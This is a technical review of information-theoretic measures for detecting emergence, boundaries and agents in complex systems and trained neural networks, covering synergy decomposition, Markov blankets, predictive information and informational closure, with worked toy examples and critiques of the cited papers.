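Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers should use information decomposition whenever they claim that a system is more than the sum of its parts, because such claims now rest on informal judgements that nobody can compare or refute. They propose calling behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. Simpler measures don't separate synergy from redundancy, even though losing any one part may destroy synergistic information but leaves redundant information intact.

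Their clearest example is an experiment by Riedl with groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group tried to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents were told only whether the total was too high or too low, not how many other agents there were or what they had guessed. In some groups the agents got no further instructions, in some each agent got a different persona, and in some the agents got personas and were also told to think about what the others might do.

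With the group's error as V, both Ψ and the synergy between pairs of agents were significantly above zero. But the groups without further instructions also showed strong synergy over time, although their agents coordinated little. A separate measure of the stability of collective behaviour rose only in the groups whose agents thought about each other. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination. Riedl and Rosas take this to mean that a successful group needs both a shared aim and different roles. If so, high synergy alone is not enough to distinguish a group that works as one agent from a group of agents that only affect the same total.

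### Nineteen ways to measure redundancy

The framework's most basic difficulty is that its users do not agree on how to define redundancy. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus on the best. Critics rejected Williams and Beer's original rule early on because it assigns two independent coin flips one bit of shared information about a target that simply records both results. The minimum rule has the same flaw.

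A perfect measure may be impossible. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, proved that no decomposition can have all three of these properties:

- no part is ever negative;
- redundant information about a two-part target is the amount about the first part plus the amount about the second once the first is known;
- relabelling the values of a variable changes nothing.

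Three binary variables are enough to show the conflict. Let Z be the XOR of two fair coins, X and Y, and let the target be the state of all three, which has 2 bits of entropy. Each variable alone carries 1 bit about this state. Any two of them determine the third, so we can write the state as (X, Y), (X, Z) or (Y, Z). The second property then makes the redundancy within each pair zero. The three variables therefore carry 3 separate bits about a state that has only 2, so some other part must be negative.

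*The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) traces the problem to the assumption that information divides into separate pieces that add up to the total. In the same system, any two bits determine the third, but only together. Counting 1 bit of synergy for each of the three gives 3 bits, which is more than the system's total entropy of 2 bits.

Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that some of the desirable properties conflict, but reply that many measures agree in practice. They advise researchers to choose one that suits their data and repeat the analysis with another. The choice can still change the results substantially. For the AND gate, the minimum rule gives 0.5 bits of synergy, while another measure that Riedl and Rosas work through gives 0.31 bits. That measure defines synergy as the most information anyone could reveal about the output without revealing anything about either input. It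 is also unclear which rule was used to identify the synergistic core. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues give the formula for Williams and Beer's original rule, but Riedl and Rosas, one of whom worked on both papers, describe the same analysis as using the minimum rule.

### Pairs, and the penalty for redundancy

Both studies of trained networks applied ΦID to two series at a time, because the number of parts grows quickly with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579, and ΦID squares these numbers. But an analysis of pairs can miss all the information a system carries about its next state. If a system preserves the parity of three bits and is otherwise random, no pair of bits gives any information about any pair at the next step, so every pairwise score is zero, although Ψ for the parity is 1 bit.

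Ψ avoids this restriction, but a negative score is inconclusive because Ψ is one of the fast scores that subtract shared information repeatedly. Suppose a network stores a changeable goal, left or right, in three identical units that hold it from one step to the next. The current goal provides 1 bit of information about the next goal, as does each unit, so Ψ = 1 − 3 = −2 bits.

Sas and colleagues correct for this by adding back what was subtracted too often. In its simplest form, the correction adds (n − 1) times the information that all n parts share about the next value of V. This raised the average score from −1.39 to 0.66 in a simulated flock whose ten birds circled together without avoiding each other, and the score from about zero to 0.98 in schools of ten real fish. With the full correction, the tightly circling flock scored higher than the loosely flying one, which had scored higher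 before.

For the three identical units, the correction adds 2 bits and brings the score to zero. This is correct under the theory's definition, since one unit is enough to read the goal, but it also means that a plainly stored goal will not count as emergent.

The correction can also give a positive score where there is no emergence, because it needs a measure of redundancy and Sas and colleagues used the minimum rule. For the two unconnected units that keep their values forever, with V defined as the pair, the uncorrected score is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The minimum rule counts the units as sharing 1 bit, so the corrected score is 1 bit. McSharry and colleagues used the same correction for the final check on their learned variables, so a variable that only lists several independent units could also give a positive result in that check.

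## Markov blankets: finding an agent by its boundary

The scores in the previous sections mostly describe a whole network or the links between its parts, so an analyst still has to decide where a possible agent begins and ends. A Markov blanket is a definition of the boundary itself. It is a set of variables which, once known, makes the inside of a system independent of the outside. If Z is the inside, S the outside and B the blanket, the condition is

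I(Z; S | B) = 0

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to simplify probabilistic reasoning, since anyone estimating a variable can ignore everything outside its blanket.

### Blankets in a graph

Suppose the arrows in a graph show which variables directly influence which, and no path of arrows leads back to its start. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a burglar alarm. A cat or a burglar causes motion, and motion or a power surge sets off the alarm. Two neighbours, Gloria and John, phone when they hear the alarm, but John's tinnitus sometimes makes him phone when it hasn't gone off. The blanket of "motion" is the cat, the burglar, the alarm and the power surge, while the blanket of John's call is the alarm and the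 tinnitus.

The power surge is in the first blanket because two causes of the same effect become dependent once the effect is known. If the alarm has gone off and there was no surge, motion is more likely. The earlier example of two coins and their XOR is an extreme case of this dependence.

### Blankets over time

An agent interacts with its surroundings in a loop, so a graph without loops cannot describe it unless each moment gets its own set of variables. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, write the condition as three equations, for external variables s, blanket variables b and internal variables z:

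- ds/dt = f(s, b) + noise
- db/dt = g(s, b, z) + noise
- dz/dt = k(b, z) + noise

The internal variables do not appear in the first equation, and the external ones do not appear in the third, so the two sides can affect each other only through b. For an agent, b divides into sensory variables, which carry influence inwards, and active variables, which carry it outwards. In a robot, the camera readings are sensory, the motor commands are active, the controller's memory is internal and the room is external.

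These equations guarantee independence given the whole history of b, but not given its current value alone. Suppose a fair coin is tossed outside the system every second and each result is added to a list. A sensor copies the latest result with a delay of one second, and an internal memory copies the sensor after another second. The memory never reads the list directly, but it always holds an older result than the sensor does, and that result is still on the list. The memory and the list therefore share 1 bit of information given only the sensor's current value, and none given the sensor's whole history.

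### From boundary to agent

The idea of treating Markov blankets as the boundaries of agents comes from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed with colleagues. According to this principle, we can describe a system with a Markov blanket as if its internal states inferred the causes of its sensory states and its active states kept those sensory states within an expected range. A system described this way resembles an agent. The usual example is a cell, with its membrane as the blanket.

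Finding a blanket would also let us calculate an agent's policy without understanding its interior. Beck and Ramstead point out that the joint statistics of the sensory and active variables determine the policy, which is the probability of each action given past observations. We could then try to infer goals from the policy. But the equations stay the same when s and z are exchanged, so the same statistics also give the "policy" of the environment, and the definition does not specify which side is the agent.

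Friston's best-known demonstration, from 2013, simulates a "primordial soup" of particles that attract and repel each other at short range. As Bruineberg and colleagues describe it, Friston recorded which particles influenced which others electrochemically, chose the eight most densely connected as the internal states, and traced their parents, children and co-parents. These formed the blanket, which surrounded the eight particles like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, because particles that interact only at short range will have neighbours as their parents and children. They also note that the result depends on leaving out the simulation's other forces and on the threshold for counting two particles as connected.

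A Markov blanket is not enough to identify an agent. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* gives the example of a rock, whose boundary is clearer than a living thing's and usually lasts longer. The post considers requiring the information exchanged across the blanket to fall between a lower bound, which would exclude rocks, and an upper bound, which would exclude pure noise, but a thermometer could still qualify. One commenter objected that a hammer destroys a rock's boundary, while an injured person acts to preserve theirs. Acting to preserve a boundary is a better criterion for organisms than for trained networks, whose boundaries persist because their weights are fixed.

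### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the literature confuses two concepts. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a model and shows which variables matter for estimating another, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a physical boundary in the world. They compare the confusion to mistaking the contour lines on a map for the mountains. The mathematics supports Pearl blankets, but Friston blankets need further philosophical assumptions.

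A Markov blanket can differ from an agent's physical boundary, as the knee-jerk reflex shows. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick if the brain sends a motor command or if a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon. The command and the hammer are both parents of the spinal signal, so the hammer is a co-parent of the command and belongs to the command's Markov blanket. Under Friston's rules, the hammer is then one of the patient's sensory states. A more detailed graph would put other variables between the hammer and the neurons, which would change the blanket even though the patient stayed the same.

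In reply, Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, argued that both kinds of blanket are ordinary Markov blankets, one in static inference and the other in systems that change over time. Similarly, the number 1 is the same number among the whole numbers and the real numbers, although its properties differ between them. Ramstead also holds that scientific models are useful fictions, so it is legitimate to use blankets to model the boundaries of organisms. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the distinction but see a continuum between its extremes, along which a model can become more realistic as researchers add mechanisms to it. They also distinguish between being a model and having one. For example, an observer can describe the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed as performing inference,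 but the governor does not have a model that it uses to do so.

Part of this dispute disappears for trained networks, because the analyst knows exactly which units feed into which and doesn't have to infer the graph. However, the blankets still depend on the analyst's choice of variables. Co-parents are also a bigger problem, because in a fully connected layer, a unit's co-parents are all the other units in the layer, whether or not they have anything to do with its function.

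### Does sparse wiring produce a blanket?

Early work on the free energy principle assumed that a blanket would arise wherever the inside and outside had no direct connection. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested this in the simplest suitable systems, which were linear, noisy and weakly coupled. They looked for blankets in the steady state, the long-run distribution of the system's variables at a single moment. Blankets that met the theory's other conditions existed only in a narrow range of parameters, and the systems in that range generally lacked the sparse, asymmetric connections expected between an organism and its surroundings. The early assumption can fail because influences that circulate in a loop create dependencies between variables that have no direct connection.

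Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, measured the leakage I(Z; S | B) in two nonlinear systems. One was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each a set of three equations with chaotic solutions. An earlier study using a Gaussian approximation had reported a blanket in this pair. Aguilera and colleagues simulated 10 million trajectories, divided each of the six variables into 25 bins, and found clear leakage. This estimate would be suspect on its own, because the bins create about 244 million possible cells for only 10 million samples, but the same method gave nearly zero leakage when they disconnected the two Lorenz systems.

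The other system had six on-off units, few enough to calculate the leakage exactly. The leakage was zero when every pair of connected units influenced each other equally, and appeared when the influences were unequal. It tended to grow with the system's entropy production, which measures how different the system would look if time ran backwards. Trained recurrent networks also have unequal weights in the two directions, so a test that uses data from single moments will probably find leakage in them too.

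Defenders of the principle replied by narrowing the claim. *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020) had already restricted it to certain forms of sparse coupling and acknowledged that early formulations did not make this explicit. Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, derived the exact condition for systems with a Gaussian steady state. In the linear case,

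J = (Q − Γ)H

Each entry of J is the direct effect of one variable on another's rate of change. Γ is the strength of the noise, and Q describes circulating flow, the motion that keeps a system cycling instead of settling down. An entry of H is zero exactly when two variables are independent given all the others. Without circulation, Q is zero and J = −ΓH. Since Γ only rescales the rows, J and H have zeros in the same places, and missing connections guarantee a blanket. With circulation, an entry of J is a sum of several terms. If the outside variable e has no direct input from the inside variable m, the two are independent given the rest only if

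Σ Q(e, i) H(i, m) = 0

where the sum runs over all variables i other than e.

Heins and Da Costa expect this to hold in most large systems with local interactions, because Q and H are then mostly zeros and their nonzero entries rarely coincide. For example, if two rows each have four nonzero entries in random places, the chance that none coincide is 7 percent for rows of length 10 and 98 percent for rows of length 1,000. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) similarly concludes that blankets are rare in small systems and ubiquitous in large ones. According to Ramstead's *One person's modus ponens* (2022), a mathematical proof supports this, although it concerns "soft" blankets, which may leak. The proof uses an index that is zero for a perfect blanket and shows that it approaches zero as systems grow.

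Aguilera and colleagues, who studied systems with only six variables, called the benefit of high dimensionality speculative. Heins was also an author of that paper, so the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about which systems are typical. The argument is weaker for densely connected networks. In a recurrent layer where every unit feeds every other, the number of connections per unit grows with the layer, and there is no reason to expect that nonzero entries won't coincide. If blankets are ubiquitous in large systems, finding one is little evidence that the system contains an agent.

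### A detector that labels each element

Beck and Ramstead accept that blankets are too common to define objects, since every microscopic element has one at every moment. They add a principle of parsimony, by which the best division into inside, blanket and outside is the one that gives the simplest accurate description of the whole system. Their detector also lets the boundary move. A flame travelling along a fuse consists of different material at every moment, so no fixed set of particles could be its blanket.

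The detector assumes that a few hidden variables summarise each of the three groups, and that their next values are a linear function of their current ones plus noise. Two blocks of the matrix are fixed at zero:

| Next value of | Depends on outside | Depends on blanket | Depends on inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | yes | yes | 0 |
| Blanket | yes | yes | yes |
| Inside | 0 | yes | yes |

Every observed element also has a label at each moment: outside, blanket or inside. The label determines which group of hidden variables generates the element's data. Labels can change over time, but an element's label cannot change from outside to inside without first becoming blanket.

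The algorithm works out the labels, the hidden variables and the matrix together by variational inference, which replaces an intractable probability calculation with a search for the best approximation. It estimates the labels while holding the hidden variables fixed, then estimates the hidden variables given the labels, then updates the matrix and other parameters, and repeats. Each round raises a score that rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each dataset and kept the run with the highest score.

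They tested it on four simulations:

- **Newton's cradle.** Five hanging balls pass momentum from one end to the other. In the most common solution, the moving balls were the object, the still ones were the environment, and balls briefly became the blanket during collisions. In another, the still balls were the blanket between the moving balls on either side. An older detector with fixed labels always chose an object centred on the middle ball, however the balls moved.
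- **A burning fuse.** The algorithm labelled the flame as the object and its front and back edges as the blanket. Some runs instead chose the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower. The flame's position was most strongly correlated with the environment's hidden variables, while the internal ones followed the release of heat.
- **The Lorenz attractor.** A single point moves chaotically around two lobes. The algorithm labelled it "object" near one lobe, "environment" near the other and "blanket" in between.
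- **A simulated cell.** Particles gathered into a nucleus and a membrane. The algorithm allowed for 11 objects and used five: the initial disorder, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus.

The algorithm found these mostly sensible divisions without labelled examples. But the balls, the fuse and the Lorenz point pursue no goal, so they serve as non-agent controls, and the algorithm found an object in each. Beck and Ramstead intended this, since they were looking for objects in general. In the Lorenz case, the "object" is one phase of a point's motion rather than a separate thing. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, observes that the algorithm finds whichever blanket the data support best, with no guidance about function, and therefore adds functional requirements to adapt it to product design. Someone looking for agents would similarly have to add a requirement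 about goals, and would then no longer be searching without a hypothesis.

Labels that move could be useful in a transformer, where the same content can pass from one token position to another. However, Beck and Ramstead did not test a trained network, and their version treats every nonlinear effect in the hidden dynamics as noise. They say it divides systems sensibly but does not predict reliably.

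### A detector that clusters first

A simpler detector groups the variables before it tests for a blanket. It works as follows:

1. Discard variables that hardly ever change.
2. Sort the rest into N clusters, so that variables in the same cluster share a lot of mutual information.
3. Within each cluster, separate the sensory and active variables from the internal ones, and treat everything outside the cluster as external.
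4. Measure the mutual information between the next internal state and the next external state, given the cluster's current state. If it exceeds a small threshold ε, reduce N and start again.

The method needs a threshold because real boundaries always leak some information. In simulations of simple controllers in a shared environment, it merged agents that interacted or used the same resources. This happened partly because the method can only respond to a failed test by using fewer, larger clusters, and a single cluster containing everything automatically passes because nothing is left outside. Agents that cooperate or compete are therefore the hardest to separate.

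The method also counted separate devices as one agent if they behaved identically. For example, two solar panels may share information only because they respond to the same sunlight. The clustering step doesn't condition on the sunlight, so it groups the panels, and the combined cluster passes the leakage test. In a network, duplicate attention heads in different circuits could end up in one cluster for the same reason.

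Variables that change rarely are also easy to misclassify without a long recording. A goal is likely to be one of these variables, and the first step discards any goal that training has fixed completely.

### Every layer of a network is a blanket

Even an ideal detector would face a more basic difficulty. In a plain layered network without noise, each layer is a function of the one before. Let h(j), h(ℓ) and h(k) be the activations of an earlier, a middle and a later layer. Anyone who knows the middle layer can calculate the later one exactly, so no uncertainty about it remains, and knowing the earlier layer as well cannot reduce it further:

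I(h(j); h(k) | h(ℓ)) = H(h(k) | h(ℓ)) − H(h(k) | h(ℓ), h(j)) = 0 − 0 = 0

Every full layer is therefore a perfect blanket between the layers before and after it. This derivation doesn't depend on the weights, so a policy that plays chess well, an untrained copy with random weights, and a network that always outputs zero all score the same. If each layer adds its own independent noise, the two entropies are no longer zero, but they are still equal, so the result is the same.

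Rounding the activations can make an analyst measure leakage where there is none. Suppose a unit copies an input that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the next unit outputs 1 if the number is odd and 0 otherwise. If the analyst sorts the first unit's values into two bins, 0–1 and 2–3, knowing the bin doesn't help predict the output, but knowing the input still determines it. The analyst therefore measures 1 bit of leakage instead of zero.

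For a transformer, the blanket is the residual stream at all token positions after a given layer ℓ, written R(ℓ). The next layer's attention heads and other units read only from R(ℓ) and add their outputs to it, so R(ℓ) determines every later stream. Therefore, I(R(j); R(k) | R(ℓ)) = 0 for any earlier layer j and later layer k, whatever the weights. A single position is not enough, because later heads can bring in information from earlier positions. The outputs of one layer's heads are not enough either, because the stream also carries information from earlier layers that bypasses those heads.

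The text so far is another blanket. It determines all of a transformer's activations, so once the text is known, they add no information about the next token, and I(activations; next token | text) = 0. This also holds for random weights. The activations can still be useful to an interpretability researcher, who usually cannot work out what the model will do from the text alone, but this measure does not capture that usefulness.

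### Recurrent policies and leakage thresholds

A recurrent policy carries an internal state from one step to the next, updates it from each observation, and uses it to choose an action. The internal state and the environment are conditionally independent given the full history of observations and actions, provided that any noise on the two sides is independent. This is true for any weights, and it identifies only the outer boundary that engineers set.

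Leakage at a single moment depends on what the policy has learned. If a policy remembers something about its surroundings that it can no longer observe, it leaks, like the memory that holds an older coin toss, because it shares information with the outside that the current observation and action may not contain. A policy that remembers nothing passes the test more easily. A world model requires some memory of the surroundings, so a search for the tightest blanket would favour policies without a world model.

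The strict definition also fails to find smaller agents inside a fully connected recurrent layer. Every unit influences every other unit at the next step, so the blanket of any group contains all the remaining units, leaving none outside it.

If a blanket is allowed to leak some information, its location can depend on the network's weights. An analyst could look for a small set of units that lets at most ε bits past it, then check whether the trained network has tighter boundaries than copies with random weights. Tighter boundaries would reflect learning, but not necessarily agency. For example, an image classifier that passes everything through a layer of ten units has a small blanket that leaks nothing, even though the classifier has no goal.

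The result would also depend on the leakage threshold ε. Suppose a layer has two units, a and b, where a is a fair coin and b is independently 1 in one percent of cases. The output is a XOR b, so it equals a unless b is 1. Given a alone, the leakage is the entropy of b, about 0.08 bits. With ε set to 0.1 bits, a counts as the whole boundary, and the search would ignore b even if b were the unit that switched the network to a different goal.

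## Predictive information and closure: finding an agent by how far it determines itself

One way to look for an agent is to find a Markov blanket, which separates a part of a system from its surroundings. Another is to measure how far a part determines its own future. If some part of a network holds a plan from one step to the next, its past should help predict what it does later.

### Coins and alternating sequences

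Predictive information is the mutual information between a process's past and its future. For a process whose statistics stay the same over time, Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, write it as

I(past; future) = H(T) + H(T′) − H(T + T′)

where H(T) is the entropy of a stretch of T steps. Three tosses of a fair coin have 3 bits of entropy and six have 6 bits, so three past tosses carry 3 + 3 − 6 = 0 bits about the next three.

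If a sequence alternates between 0 and 1 and an observer doesn't know which came first, any stretch of it has two possible versions, so the past, the future and the two together each have 1 bit of entropy. The predictive information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. *Synchronizing to Periodicity* (Feldman and Crutchfield, 2002) explains that a sequence that repeats every P steps has log₂ P bits, whatever pattern it repeats. A constant sequence has P = 1, so it has zero bits, the same as the coin.

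Bialek and colleagues connect predictive information to behaviour by pointing out that acting takes time, so observations can guide an action only if they carry information about the future. But the measure is symmetric, so the future carries as much information about the past as the past does about the future. A high value therefore doesn't distinguish a process that steers toward an outcome from one that keeps a record of what happened to it.

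Predictive information also doesn't require anything like an agent. One example is an endless stream made by repeatedly tossing two coins and recording both results, then their XOR. *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* gives this stream 2 bits of predictive information, twice as much as the alternating sequence. A transformer that predicted the stream well would need a belief state, which is a running estimate of where the source is in its cycle and what it has just produced. Its activations would therefore carry predictive information that came from the data.

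### Dividing the credit between a part and its surroundings

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, built a theory of biological individuals on the same idea. They wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find individuals with little idea of what life there looks like. In their theory, an individual is a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. Individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals and don't need a membrane.

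Let S be the current state of a candidate part, E the current state of everything else, and S′ the part's next state. Together, S and E carry this much information about S′:

I(S, E; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | S, E)

Subtracting and adding H(S′ | S) splits this into what the part reveals alone and what the surroundings add. Doing the same with H(S′ | E) gives the surroundings the credit first:

- I(S, E; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(E; S′ | S)
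- I(S, E; S′) = I(E; S′) + I(S; S′ | E)

Three of these terms define kinds of individuality:

- **A\* = I(S; S′)**, organismal individuality, is high for a part that predicts itself. Krakauer and colleagues have in mind organisms that carry inside them both private information and information about their environment.
- **A = I(S; S′ | E)**, colonial individuality, is what the part adds once the surroundings are known. It suits microbial colonies, which share little information with their environment and regulate themselves by interacting with it.
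- **nC = I(E; S′ | S)**, environmental determination, is what the surroundings add once the part is known, which is the one-step transfer entropy from the surroundings to the part. It suits structures such as vortices, which a temperature gradient can produce in a fluid.

Some small cases show how these differ. All values are in bits, and each part has two states unless it never changes.

| Part and surroundings | A* | A | nC | A* − A |
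|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part keeps a random bit, surroundings unrelated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Part copies a new outside coin toss at each step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Part takes the XOR of itself and a new outside toss | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Part and surroundings alternate in step | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Part copies surroundings that rarely change | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Part never changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

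In information decomposition, A* is redundant information plus the part's unique information, and A is synergistic information plus that same unique information. A* minus A is therefore redundancy minus synergy. Since A* and A are ordinary mutual informations, this difference doesn't depend on which of the many definitions of redundancy one uses.

In the discussion of an earlier version of the theory, *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) expected A* − A to be high for colonies whose members interact synergistically with their environment. This gets the sign wrong, because synergy lowers the difference, as the XOR row shows. In the 2020 version, they assign colonies to A instead.

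### Closure, trivial and non-trivial

A part is informationally closed if nC = 0, meaning that once you know the part's current state, looking outside doesn't help you predict its next state. The outside can still affect a closed part. Suppose the surroundings flip between 0 and 1 at each step, and the part's next value is the opposite of their current value. The part then always matches the surroundings, as in the fourth row, and every value it takes comes from outside. It is still closed, because its current state is enough to predict its next one.

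Closure also means that a part's state two steps ago doesn't help predict its next state once its current state is known. So if older history does help, an analyst can conclude, without recording the surroundings, that the part is open. If older history doesn't help, the part may still be open. The part that copies coin tosses is completely open, but its past states don't help predict its next one.

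A part can be closed simply because the outside is irrelevant to it. Non-trivial informational closure excludes such parts by requiring that the surroundings do carry information about the part's future, but none that the part lacks. Its usual score is

NTIC = I(E; S′) − nC = A* − A

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed this in 2006. They saw it as an abstract notion of modelling, *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) explains, because a system that models its environment can anticipate what the environment will do to it. If that were right, a high score would point to a world model, which an agent should contain, and researchers wouldn't have to specify what the model looks like.

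### Dead neurons, slow units and clocks

A dead neuron, which outputs the same value on every input, is perfectly closed, so a search for the part with the lowest nC would return it first. NTIC and predictive information both give it zero. This solves the problem for completely dead units, but a goal that training has fixed also scores zero.

Units that are almost dead still get a misleadingly low nC. If an unpredictable outside event switches a unit on once in a thousand steps, nC is only about 0.01 bits, although the outside determines everything the unit does. Dividing nC by the unit's entropy corrects this and gives a ratio of 1, but the ratio is undefined for a unit that never changes.

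Units that change slowly appear to have memory. *Complexity Through Nonextensivity* shows that when a process's next state depends only on its current one, its predictive information is at most the logarithm of the number of states, and that the process must maintain memory for a long time to come close to this limit. A unit that rarely changes comes close, but it may change slowly only because its input does.

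The main worked example in Krakauer and colleagues' 2020 paper has this problem. It consists of two units, a system and an environment, and lets them adjust how strongly the system depends on itself, on the environment and on the two jointly. When the environment has memory and the system depends strongly on it, A* is high while A and nC are low. They interpret this as the system adapting to its environment. But with the setting they chose, the environment keeps its state about 98 percent of the time, and a unit that only copied the environment, with no memory of its own, would have the values in the fifth row of the table.

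A gives the right answer here because conditioning on the environment removes everything the unit copied. But this works only if the analyst has recorded the relevant part of the environment; otherwise A is also 0.87 bits. The result also depends on the length of the time step. The copying unit looks like a strong individual over one step, where A* is 0.87 bits, but not over 50 steps, where A* is about 0.02 bits.

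A clock is harder to exclude. To someone who doesn't know when it started, a clock that shows the hour on a 24-hour dial has log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits of predictive information, an A* of 4.6 bits and an nC of zero. If its reading is independent of its surroundings, NTIC is zero. But if it shows the right time, the position of the sun predicts its next reading as well as its current reading does. A is then zero and NTIC is 4.6 bits, the highest value possible for a part with 24 states. So an accurate clock gets the maximum score on a measure intended to detect modelling, although it pursues no goal. A unit in a network that tracked the token position in a text, or the number of steps since a game began, would be a clock of this kind.

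Biehl and Kanai found a similar case in a system that can be interpreted as a model. It observes a series of independent random events and updates its beliefs about their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which amounts to adding 1 to the count of whatever just happened. NTIC, calculated here from all past observations, is the entropy of the counts minus the entropy of one observation. For a fair coin it is 0 after one toss, about 1.0 bit after four and 3.4 bits after a hundred, and it keeps growing without limit. Yet nC stays at 1 bit, because the earlier counts don't help predict the next toss. A high NTIC therefore doesn't even guarantee closure, and a mechanical tally counter would score the same as the Bayesian learner.

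One way to exclude clocks is to count only the information about the environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence, as *Semantic information, agency, & physics* (2018) does. The test scrambles the correlations between system and environment and checks whether the system can still keep itself in an orderly, low-entropy state. A clock set to the wrong time keeps running, so its information about the sun doesn't count. Trained networks also keep running regardless of the information they have, because their weights are fixed. An analyst would have to replace survival with something like success at a task, which would assume a goal instead of finding one.

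### Where an individual ends

Krakauer and colleagues suggest finding an individual's boundary by moving variables from the environment into the candidate one at a time and keeping those that improve the scores. They also prove that A* and A never decrease as the candidate grows. The candidate that contains every variable therefore always has the highest A*, and its nC is zero because nothing is left outside it.

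Two unconnected clocks with two states each show the problem. Each clock has an A* of 1 bit and the pair has 2 bits, so the pair scores higher although neither clock affects the other. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that precise boundaries need a penalty on size, but they don't specify which one. The size of the individual would then depend partly on the penalty chosen.

*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the theory to simulated ecosystems. It counts a group of species as an individual if the group predicts its own future better than any of its parts does and adding any other species makes the prediction worse. A* never falls when species are added, so the criterion needs some correction for size. The study reduces the environment to a single number, the total population of all other species. This makes the calculation much easier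 but misses any influence that leaves the total unchanged.

The number of candidates is another obstacle. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables can be divided into system and environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways. This is twice the already unmanageable number of ways to split a network into two groups, because it also matters which group is the system.

### Two systems with the same history

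All these quantities describe a system's recorded behavior. *Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, November 2026) proves that recorded behavior isn't enough to identify an individual. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results under Doubrovinski's direction. The central construction is simple enough to check by hand.

It uses two cellular automata, rows of cells that all update by one rule. Every cell holds two bits, a pattern bit and a message bit. In the first automaton, nothing ever changes. In the second, pattern bits stay where they are, but every message bit moves one cell to the right at each step. Both automata start with the same pattern written in two places, A and B, and with every message bit set to 0.

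Moving zeros along a row of zeros changes nothing, so both automata stay as they started and their recordings are identical. Suppose an experimenter then sets the message bits at A to random values. B never changes in the first automaton, but in the second the message travels along the row to B, delivering about one bit for each cell in A. The two copies are therefore causally connected only in the second system. Any measure calculated from the recording alone must give the same result for both systems, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

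A longer recording in which some message bits were 1 would have revealed the difference, so natural variation can sometimes substitute for an experiment. But nobody can tell from a recording whether it has exercised every connection that matters. If no recorded input activates a pathway, the recording looks the same whether or not that pathway can affect the rest of the network.

Biehl, Salge and Polani (2014), in *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure*, describe agents as networks of high-level processes, such as a sensor that writes to a memory. They require each process to predict the next one as well as the underlying physics does. They measure influence between processes by transfer entropy, but call it only "apparent control" because actual control would need a direct causal influence.

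Doubrovinski also proved that we need to know how much information arrives, not only which interventions have an effect. Suppose each cell holds eight bits. One automaton moves all eight to the next cell, while another moves only their parity and sets the rest to zero. If the starting pattern uses only the first bit of each cell, the two systems produce the same recordings, and interventions have an effect in the same places in both. But an arbitrary change to ten cells delivers 80 bits in the first system and 10 in the second.

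Doubrovinski's own definition therefore combines the two. It considers every possible change to the contents of a region and requires that at least three quarters of these changes can be identified from a later region. Up to a constant, this matches mutual information under uniformly random interventions. Like effective information, it therefore relies on settings that would rarely occur in a trained network.

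The definition also includes individuals that are not agents. In one of Doubrovinski's examples, each cell on a square grid takes the XOR of its four neighbours. Any pattern in a q-by-q square splits into four separate individuals within q steps. Interventions can show whether two parts are causally separate, but they don't show that either part pursues a goal.

### What a trained network would require

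Hardly anyone has tried these measures on neural networks, and nobody appears to have calculated A*, A or nC for a reinforcement-learning policy or a language model. In *Spiking neural networks produce informational closure by stimulus avoidance*, Masumori and Ikegami (2023) studied networks whose units communicate in brief pulses and which learn to avoid stimulation. They report that this learning can produce informational closure. However, a network can lower nC by shutting out its surroundings as well as by predicting them, and only prediction would suggest a world model. Biologists have also applied closure to living cells. *Community First Theory* (2026) sorts genetically identical single-celled organisms into those that are coupled to others and those that are informationally closed.

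For a recurrent policy, the analyst would need recordings of the candidate units, the remaining units and the environment at every step. Even a heavily summarised version would need a lot of data. With eight on-off units in the candidate and eight more on-off variables for everything else, the joint table of S, E and S′ has 2²⁴ cells, or about 16.8 million. The analyst would also have to round the activations or add noise to them to keep the quantities finite. To meet Doubrovinski's objection, the analyst would then have to set the candidate's units directly and repeat the measurement, which is at least possible in a network whose weights are known.

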